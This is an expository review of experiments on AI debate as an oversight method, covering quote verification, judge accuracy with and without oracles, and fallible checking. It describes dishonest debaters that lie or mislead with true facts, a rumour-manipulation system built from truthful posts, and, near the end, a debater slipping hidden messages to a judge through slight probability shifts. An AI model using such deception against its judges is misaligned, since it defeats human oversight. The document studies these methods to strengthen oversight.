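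In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program checks whether each quote exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quote as verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. The label doesn't show who is speaking in the story or whether that character is lying. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could in principle turn a character's question into a statement and still pass the check.

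The limit on quotes caps how much of the text the judge can see. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 characters of quotes a turn, so the debaters would need about 56 rounds to reveal an average story. Judges could end the debate whenever they liked. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge at 80% therefore needed another round to raise that probability to about 83% to make up for the deduction. Khan and colleagues instead fixed the length at three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater in each, so their judges saw no more than 900 words in total, including the arguments.

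### Judges who could skim the story

The earliest of these experiments didn't hide the story completely. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the whole text. At 250 words a minute, judges could read about 375 words in that time, or 7.5% of a typical story.

Fourteen professional writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the answers they were assigned, supporting each argument with one to three passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, with three judging each question. They always had the story, sometimes with the passages for both answers, and sometimes with both the passages and the arguments. They could click on a passage to go to its place in the story and read the sentences around it.

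Accuracy was between 62.5% and 70.2% with the story alone, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer. It rose to between 72.3% and 74.0% with the passages. Adding the arguments lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%. The passages also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54.

The judges had some trouble using the writers' arguments and passages. Each additional passage made them about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and nearly a quarter of those who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. In a pilot, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference.

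One explanation was that neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish and colleagues addressed this in their two-turn study by hiring ten writers to write counter-arguments to the existing arguments. They also kept only the better half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, long enough to read about a quarter of a story. Judges who had the story and the passages chose correctly 74.8% of the time, chose wrongly about 17% of the time, and otherwise abstained. They were correct 72.8% of the time when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. The differences were too small to rule out chance.

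These results show that selected passages can help a judge who is short of time, and that arguments about the passages may add nothing. They are weaker evidence about debate with a judge who has no other source of information. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges could pay little attention to the arguments because they could learn enough by skimming. The writers also had less reason to be honest than debaters in a longer exchange, since nobody would answer their last statement.

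### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story entirely and let the judge question the debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancies only in June.

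The judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story. The average debate revealed 3.5% of it, or about 175 words, while the average consultancy revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues think a consultant needs more quotes because nothing else makes the consultant believable. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even if no quote directly supports it.

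GPT-4 also served as the debater and the consultant, with people still judging. It quoted much less and often repeated itself. Judges saw roughly 1.7% of the story in its debates but were right 78% of the time, and they saw roughly 2.6% in its consultancies but were right 80% of the time. Of the four conditions, judges were least accurate in the one where they saw the most text.

The skill of the consultant hiding the evidence explains much of this. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were so clumsy.

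Judges gave about two dozen mistaken verdicts in each of the human conditions. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of these mistakes, and a single mistake could have several.

- In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater didn't present an important piece of evidence when it was needed.
- In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply.
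- In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

The scores are less impressive than the accuracy. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges of human debates did only slightly better, averaging −0.89, and judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. They lost points for extra rounds, and also lost many by being very confident in wrong answers. A judge who is 95% sure and wrong scores −4.3 before any deduction for rounds.

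### AI debaters, with and without quotes

Khan and colleagues used AI debaters with more success. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments and then, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive one. The experimenters collected 953 judgements from 21 people on 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy.

When GPT-4-Turbo also served as the judge, it was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that it was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it saw the whole story. These figures come from 47 questions, so any of them could be off by several points, but debate still outperformed consultancy in a larger test with 400 questions.

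Consultancy scored low partly because the judge was gullible. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the New York University researchers says this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultants argue for the wrong answer in half of all cases, so a judge who agrees with them that often can be right at most 60% of the time, whatever they quote. The human comparison, 88% against 78%, is probably a better guide to how much the opponent contributed.

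Khan and colleagues also tested what the quotes contributed by running debates and consultancies in which the AI could use only quotes, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was by far the highest with quotes alone. It was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Arguments mostly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer.

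This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' finding that judges did best with passages and no arguments. A debater with the right answer can usually find a passage that supports it fairly directly. A debater with the wrong answer has weaker passages and gains more from the chance to explain them. Many of the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates seem to have noticed this, as 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotes.

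This doesn't mean debaters should always stay silent. The proofs in which a judge needs only one check depend on debaters making claims, such as a running total, that an opponent can attack at an exact place. Free-form arguments about a story commit debaters to less, and a debater can lose one point without losing the debate. For questions about what a story implies rather than states, the judge may also need help connecting the quotes.

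Arguments without quotes bring back the problem of the hidden coin. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge couldn't detect it. Verification doesn't fully protect AI judges either, because they sometimes gave weight to unverified quotes despite being instructed not to.

Poor quote selection remained the main cause of mistakes. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Often the story contained a passage that clearly proved the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said, but the debater didn't use it. In 26% of these debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. A larger quote limit might prevent some of these mistakes, but choosing better quotes within the same limit would have prevented many of them.

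### More rounds or better debaters

None of these experiments changed only the number of quotes. Khan and colleagues came closest by varying the number of rounds from one to six, but more rounds give the judge more arguments as well as more quotes.

AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly worse after the second round. Khan and colleagues suspect that the extra rounds helped the dishonest debater because the honest one kept missing the best quotes. Accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds, possibly because the judge had more chances to ask questions and became less inclined to agree.

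Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This was surprising, since the judges could ask about whatever they were most unsure of. However, they still relied on the debaters for answers, unlike the judges in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, who put factual questions to a separate model.

Khan and colleagues compared 20 versions of the debater, which used different models and different amounts of selection among possible arguments. The versions that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often when they debated copies of themselves. They tended to use longer quotes, and more of their quotes passed verification. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate.

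None of these debaters had been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by having it debate copies of itself about hidden QuALITY stories. Each debater spoke twice. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that speaker's answer at the end of the debate, so the training didn't use the correct answers.

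An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Training models to debate then raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such gain.

Double consultancy, in which neither speaker replies to the other, closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. In these experiments, an opponent may therefore help more by selecting quotes for the other answer than by refuting arguments.

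Using several judges can help as much as improving the debaters. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They don't know how much of the gain came from cancelling out the judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling out the debaters' mistakes. If different debates on the same question brought out different quotes, the group also saw more of the story than any one judge did.

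### Accuracy at each level of access

The table puts the four studies with comparable figures side by side. Each column is one study and one type of judge.

| What the judge could see | Khan and colleagues, AI judge | Khan and colleagues, people | Michael and colleagues, people | Parrish and colleagues, 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 48% | 60% | – | – | – |
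| Quotes, from a consultant | 54% | 78% | 74% | – | – |
| Quotes, from two debaters | 76% | 88% | 84% | – | – |
| Limited reading | – | – | – | 63–70% | – |
| Limited reading, with passages for both answers | – | – | – | 72–74% | 75% |
| Limited reading, with passages and arguments | – | – | – | 68–72% | 72–73% |
| Full text | 92.5% | 89% | about 92.5% | – | – |

The AI judge's column is the most reliable guide to the effect of access, because it covers the same 47 questions at every level of access. Quotes from two debaters closed 62% of the gap between no text and full text on those questions, and about 60% on the larger set of 400.

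The other comparisons down a column are also within one study, except for three figures. Khan and colleagues measured people's accuracy without any text on a separate set of 24 questions. Their 89% for full access comes from the QuALITY paper, which tested other people on a broader set of hard questions. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling from how often their debaters thought a question was ambiguous or its official answer was wrong, and didn't test anyone with the full text.

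Khan and colleagues' figures for people probably overstate how much of the gap between no text and full text debate closed. By those figures, it closed 28 of 29 percentage points. But every reader with unlimited time had answered the 47 questions correctly, so the true ceiling was probably higher than the 89% measured with full text. If it was 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap.

In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges who saw about 175 words chosen by two debaters were right 84% of the time. In a different study, judges who had time to read about 375 words of their own choice were right less than 71% of the time. Two opponents may choose passages better than a hurried reader does, but Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because the studies selected their questions differently. The debate judges also had unlimited time to think and included experienced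 debaters, whereas the other judges were online workers with a minute and a half.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from a team at Google DeepMind, tested more kinds of text. It used three sets of questions about hidden articles, including a set on graduate-level science. AI judges did better after a debate with verified quotes than with no article, but worse than when they could read the article themselves. This supports the general order. Changing the number of debate rounds had little effect.

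### Missing information or missing ability

A judge who scores 92.5% with the full story can understand it without a debate, so the only thing this judge lacks is the text. A human judging future AI systems might read all the evidence and still not understand it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters and judges differ only in access to information, and the DeepMind team argues that experiments should also include differences in ability.

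Experimenters can hide information from a judge more easily than they can vary ability. When the text is hidden, they know the right answer and can be sure that the judge doesn't. A judge that can see all the evidence may ignore the debate and work out the answer itself. Stories are also convenient because debaters can usually find passages that make either answer look plausible. In debates about mathematics or general knowledge, by contrast, AI models trained to be honest often concede when assigned the wrong side, which makes debate look more effective than it is.

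The hidden text is also a fair model of some real problems. A judge who has only ten minutes to read the 500-page contract lacks information in much the same way, and a quote from page 461 supplies it. But if the dispute is about whether 8% is a "reasonable adjustment", more quotes might not help a judge who doesn't know the law.

When nothing is hidden from the judge, debate has done much worse. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate itself on ten sets of questions, with a GPT-4 judge that had the same information. On nine of the ten sets, debate was less accurate than the best simple way of asking the model directly. Using the weaker Claude 2 to judge GPT-4 debaters didn't help either. The DeepMind team tested five sets of questions on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one with images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them but was only slightly more accurate, if at all,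 than letting the judge answer alone.

One interpretation is that debate with hidden text helps mainly because the two competing debaters find useful passages for the judge. The strong results for quotes without arguments and for double consultancy fit this view. A good test would be to give the judge the same amount of text chosen by a neutral search tool, much as the pixel experiments compared debate with random cells.

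More recent work has found gains from debate that can't come from finding hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out an abstract rule for transforming a grid. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer still defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

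One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. Elasky and colleagues scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so that a judge couldn't do well by always agreeing. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

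In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions less often because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input for which a program would fail. This is close to an opponent-directed check, since the judge already had access to every relevant fact and needed to know where to look. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them.

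Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But their results suggest that even a judge with full access can benefit from debate if the critic knows more and the judge can check what it says. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference.

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, had no hidden text or verified quotes. The judges read arguments by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects such as "mirror life" and could test them only against their own knowledge. The best method of combining several people's votes reached 65.3%, compared with 57.6% for people judging alone.

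Those figures are far below the 88% for debates with verified quotes, but the difference could have other causes. About half of these participants started with a false belief, whereas people rarely have any beliefs about an obscure story. Still, the low accuracy is what we would expect if debaters are much less useful to a judge when they can't prove what they say.

A judge's ability affects its accuracy even when only the text is hidden. Khan and colleagues gave several AI judges identical debates, quotes included, and the stronger models were more accurate. People also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo on the same 47 questions. A fixed number of quotes can therefore be enough for one judge but too few, or too confusing, for another.

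Some knowledge is also difficult to quote, and a larger quote limit wouldn't help. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, built up from many cases, which might not reduce to a few pieces of evidence. An AI model may similarly have learned something from its training data without being able to cite a source that a judge could check.

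## Experiments in which the judge chooses which facts to check

In a 2026 experiment, AI judges did worse on the same debates when they could ask factual questions, even though a judge who can look up a few facts ought to do at least as well as one who can't. The larger judge gave nearly five times as many wrong verdicts when it could ask one question as when it could ask none.

### Questions about invented worlds

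The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, each a continent with several states. Each of the 106 questions required combining several facts from a description. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival. The correct answer was that it strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that it weakened the Compact, based on the fact that the Compact had lost its supply of tin and had to develop a substitute at great cost.

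Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, read the description and argued for opposing answers, making three statements each. Three debates per question produced 318 transcripts. The judge, which hadn't read the description, was either another copy of the same model or a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It could ask an oracle a limited number of times whether the description supported an assertion from the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model with access to the description, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

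| Questions allowed | Larger judge, wrong verdicts | 95% interval | Smaller judge, wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 0.9–4.1% | 18.6% | 14.7–23.2% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 6.2–12.4% | 21.4% | 17.2–26.2% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 6.7–13.1% | 26.1% | 21.6–31.2% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 3.4–8.4% | 23.0% | 18.7–27.9% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0–9.0% | – | – |

The intervals are calculated from the number of debates, which was 318 in every row except the last, and assume that the debates are independent. They aren't fully independent, because each question appears three times. If the three debates on a question always ended the same way, 318 debates would provide only as much information as 106 independent ones, and the intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide. Even then, the larger judge's extra errors with one or two questions would have only about a 2% chance of arising by luck, though its extra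 errors with five questions could easily be luck. The evidence on the smaller judge is weaker. Only its increase in errors with two questions is unlikely to be luck, and only if the debates are independent.

The judges read the same transcripts at every budget, so comparing their verdicts debate by debate would be a sharper test. The experimenter has published the transcripts and verdicts needed to do this.

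The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 7% would get all 39 right about 6% of the time. A judge who asked nothing and had an error rate of 1.9% would get all 39 right nearly half the time, so this result can't show whether 20 questions are better than none. The smaller judge has no result at this budget because long series of questions exceeded the amount of text it could process.

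### Why the judge did so well without access

With no questions, the larger judge was right roughly 98% of the time on worlds it knew nothing about. According to the hidden-coin argument, it would do no better against perfect liars than by guessing.

The debaters were small, old models by the standards of 2026, and nobody had trained them to debate. In a sample round on the blockade question, the debater with the wrong answer admitted that the Compact's iron output came to exceed its earlier bronze output, but called this misleading. It could have denied the fact instead, and a judge allowed no questions could not have detected the lie. A debater trained to win would probably learn to do this. Checks would then help the judge much more, so the experiment may understate their value against capable liars.

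The larger judge also had little room to improve. It started with 312 right verdicts and six wrong ones, so changing almost any verdict would have introduced an error. Some of its success may not be due to the debates, because the experiment did not test judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

### Two ways to misread a check

To find out what went wrong, the experimenter read debates that a judge had got right with no questions but wrong with some.

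In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the oracle rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine in iron "without dispute". The text says that the government paid but doesn't mention whether anyone disputed the fine. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed".

In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge instead picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better argument. For example, a judge might confirm that the blockade cut the Compact off from eastern tin, which would be true whichever debater was right about the blockade's overall effect.

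A better oracle could prevent many mistakes of the first kind, but even a perfect one wouldn't prevent the second. The experimenter hopes more capable judges will choose better questions and draw fewer bad inferences. The larger judge already made the second kind of mistake less often.

### What an ideal judge would do with the answers

The debaters had finished before the judge asked anything, so its questions couldn't change what they said. The judge could have ignored every answer and given the same verdict it would have given without asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected performance of someone who weighs it correctly. So the judge must have done worse because of how it weighed the answers.

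Suppose a judge is 98% sure that Alice is right after reading a debate. It asks an oracle about a claim that is true if Alice is right and false if Bob is. The oracle, which errs 10% of the time, answers "no".

Before the answer, the odds in Alice's favour were 49 to 1. The oracle answers "no" 90% of the time when Bob is right and 10% of the time when Alice is right, so a "no" divides those odds by nine. They are now 49 to 9, which means Alice still has an 84% chance of being right. The judge should be less confident but shouldn't change its verdict. If it always followed the oracle, it would be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 2% if it asked nothing.

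Without questions, the smaller judge was right about 81% of the time. For a judge who starts out 81% sure that Alice is right, the same "no" should change the verdict, because it moves the odds from about 4.4 to 1 in her favour to about 2 to 1 against her. This judge would cut its errors from 19% to 10% by following the oracle. The smaller judge's errors went up instead, which makes sense if it mostly asked about the wrong claims, such as those that are true whoever is right. A "yes" to such a claim is equally likely either way, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

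One question would not help the judge who starts at 98%, because neither answer would change its verdict. If the oracle's mistakes are independent, two questions that each bear directly on the dispute would lower the judge's error rate from 2% to about 1.4%, and five would lower it to about 0.2%. But asking the same model the same question five times might only repeat one mistake.

### Choosing the claim and naming the error

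In the proofs where one check is enough, Bob chooses what the judge asks, and the rules determine how much the answer matters. In the experiment, the judge had to decide both, although it knew the least about the dispute. No single answer settled the dispute, because the debaters hadn't committed to a step-by-step argument.

The proofs also usually assume exact answers. When answers are noisy, a judge can still put all its effort into the claim an opponent points to, but a judge that doesn't know where the error is has to spread that effort over many claims.

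Mistakes in checking can seriously harm a judge's accuracy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a theory in which a single AI argues for a claim and a fallible person checks details of the argument. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each further check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one.

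One of their examples is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 300 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and the AI says it meets them all. If it breaks one, the organiser must check 285 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding the problem. If she also wrongly finds a problem in 1% of her checks, a faultless schedule would pass all 285 only 6% of the time. If an opponent had to name the requirement that the schedule breaks, the organiser would make only one check, and a faultless schedule would pass 99% of the time.

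Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. A question that clarifies the argument can help the person decide what to check next, but a satisfactory answer isn't a reason to accept the claim. The smaller Llama judge seems not to have made this distinction. People can still follow their hunches under these rules, as long as every round has a fixed chance of using a random check instead. Li and colleagues similarly propose replacing the judge's choice with a weighted random draw.

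A follow-up experiment could keep the invented worlds and the oracle but let each debater pick one of the other's statements to check. This would show how much of the harm came from the judge's choice of questions.

### People who check for themselves

People have similar difficulties when they choose which facts to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants saw which of two answers GPT-4 chose and its reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew GPT-4 was usually right. Nobody argued for the other answer.

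GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although the increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones.

Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. How much that should count depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and a search would expose a wrong answer only one time in five. After finding no contradiction, they should be about 79% sure, so they would be far too confident if they treated the result as proof.

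Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. These suggestions didn't improve accuracy overall. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that has missed an error is, unsurprisingly, poor at suggesting where to look for it. An opponent who benefits from finding the error has a better reason to choose useful checks, but must still be able to recognise the error.

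The problem also occurs outside AI. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people evaluated news articles. Searching online made people more likely to believe false articles, mainly when the search engine returned low-quality sources. The search engine was their oracle, and its errors tended to support the false story because searches about such a story tend to turn up other sites that repeat it.

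### How much another search adds

Most studies of AI systems that look things up don't involve a debate, but they give some idea of how quickly extra searches stop helping. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found that the accuracy of AI search agents improved reliably up to about three searches. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 70% accuracy with one search to 86% with two.

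Extra searches add little when the first search has already found the relevant evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) kept the AI judge fixed and varied how the system searched for evidence about 293 claims. They first used small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. One search gave the judge all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate methods, including one that let the model decide whether to search again, used two to nine times as many model calls but produced no consistent gain.

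With a single search, the system made 62 errors on those 228 claims. In 56 of them, the judge had all the evidence. Some of these errors happened because the judge misread the evidence, and others because automatic rules overruled its verdict. In one case, the judge correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false and then entered "supported" as its verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to full-sized collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate search methods recovered the loss.

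The relevance of the evidence a judge sees can matter much more than the amount. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three AI judges to find errors in text based on a source. On one benchmark, where chance is 50%, the judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

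But the wrong material can be worse than none. A plausible but incorrect document raised a judge's false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar effect when models answered questions themselves. Llama 3.1 8B was right 32% of the time with no material and 20% with irrelevant material, compared with 78% with half the relevant material and 93% with all of it.

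A judge can avoid choosing which facts to check by checking them all. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that splits a long answer into separate facts and looks up each one on the web. On pairs of answers in which one contained deliberate errors, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% when it also had the tool's findings. But much of that improvement was possible through more careful judging alone, since a more detailed prompt raised accuracy to 78% without any look-ups, and adding the tool then gained only two more points.

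### True facts that mislead

A perfectly accurate oracle can still help a dishonest debater who misleads the judge using only true statements. Psychologists call this *paltering*, and *JANUS* (2026) applies their research on it to text written by AI models.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this. The system collects true fragments of information that seem to support a rumour and arranges them as a series of social media posts, which never present the rumour as fact. In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo place a police officer near the beginning of events and later report his death. AI models concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

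Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of them. Another AI judge, which saw the same posts and reports from five models that had read them, still accepted more than half. Rumours sometimes turn out to be true, so these figures measure belief without adequate evidence, which isn't always false belief. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full system succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% for a single model with one prompt.

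Checking these posts one by one would make matters worse for a judge who counts confirmations, because every answer would be "yes". It would be more useful to ask whether any source says that the officer died first. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that does a similar test, checking whether any single post directly supports the rumour. Giving the models its findings improved their accuracy by between 5.6 and 29 percentage points. In a debate, Bob could himself point out that no source says the officer died first, just as one writer in the reading experiments pointed out that a story never mentioned bounty hunters.

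But Bob has no reason to object if the misleading impression concerns something outside the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and Alice argues that it is. She can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. All her evidence is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge may come away with an untested belief about maintenance.

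They prove a version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol in which people disagree about individual steps. Alice must state a probability for each step, and she can shift all her probabilities very slightly up or down to convey a hidden message. In the most robust case they cover, where the sensitivity constant K is 1, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points barely affect her chance of winning. Each shift conveys almost no information, but the information adds up over a long debate.

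Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals but don't test whether it changes anyone's mind. Their proposed defence lets Bob object when Alice's figures drift in one direction over many steps, even if no single figure is far enough off to challenge. To settle such an objection, the judge has to examine the whole run of steps, so the protocol saves less effort than it was designed to.
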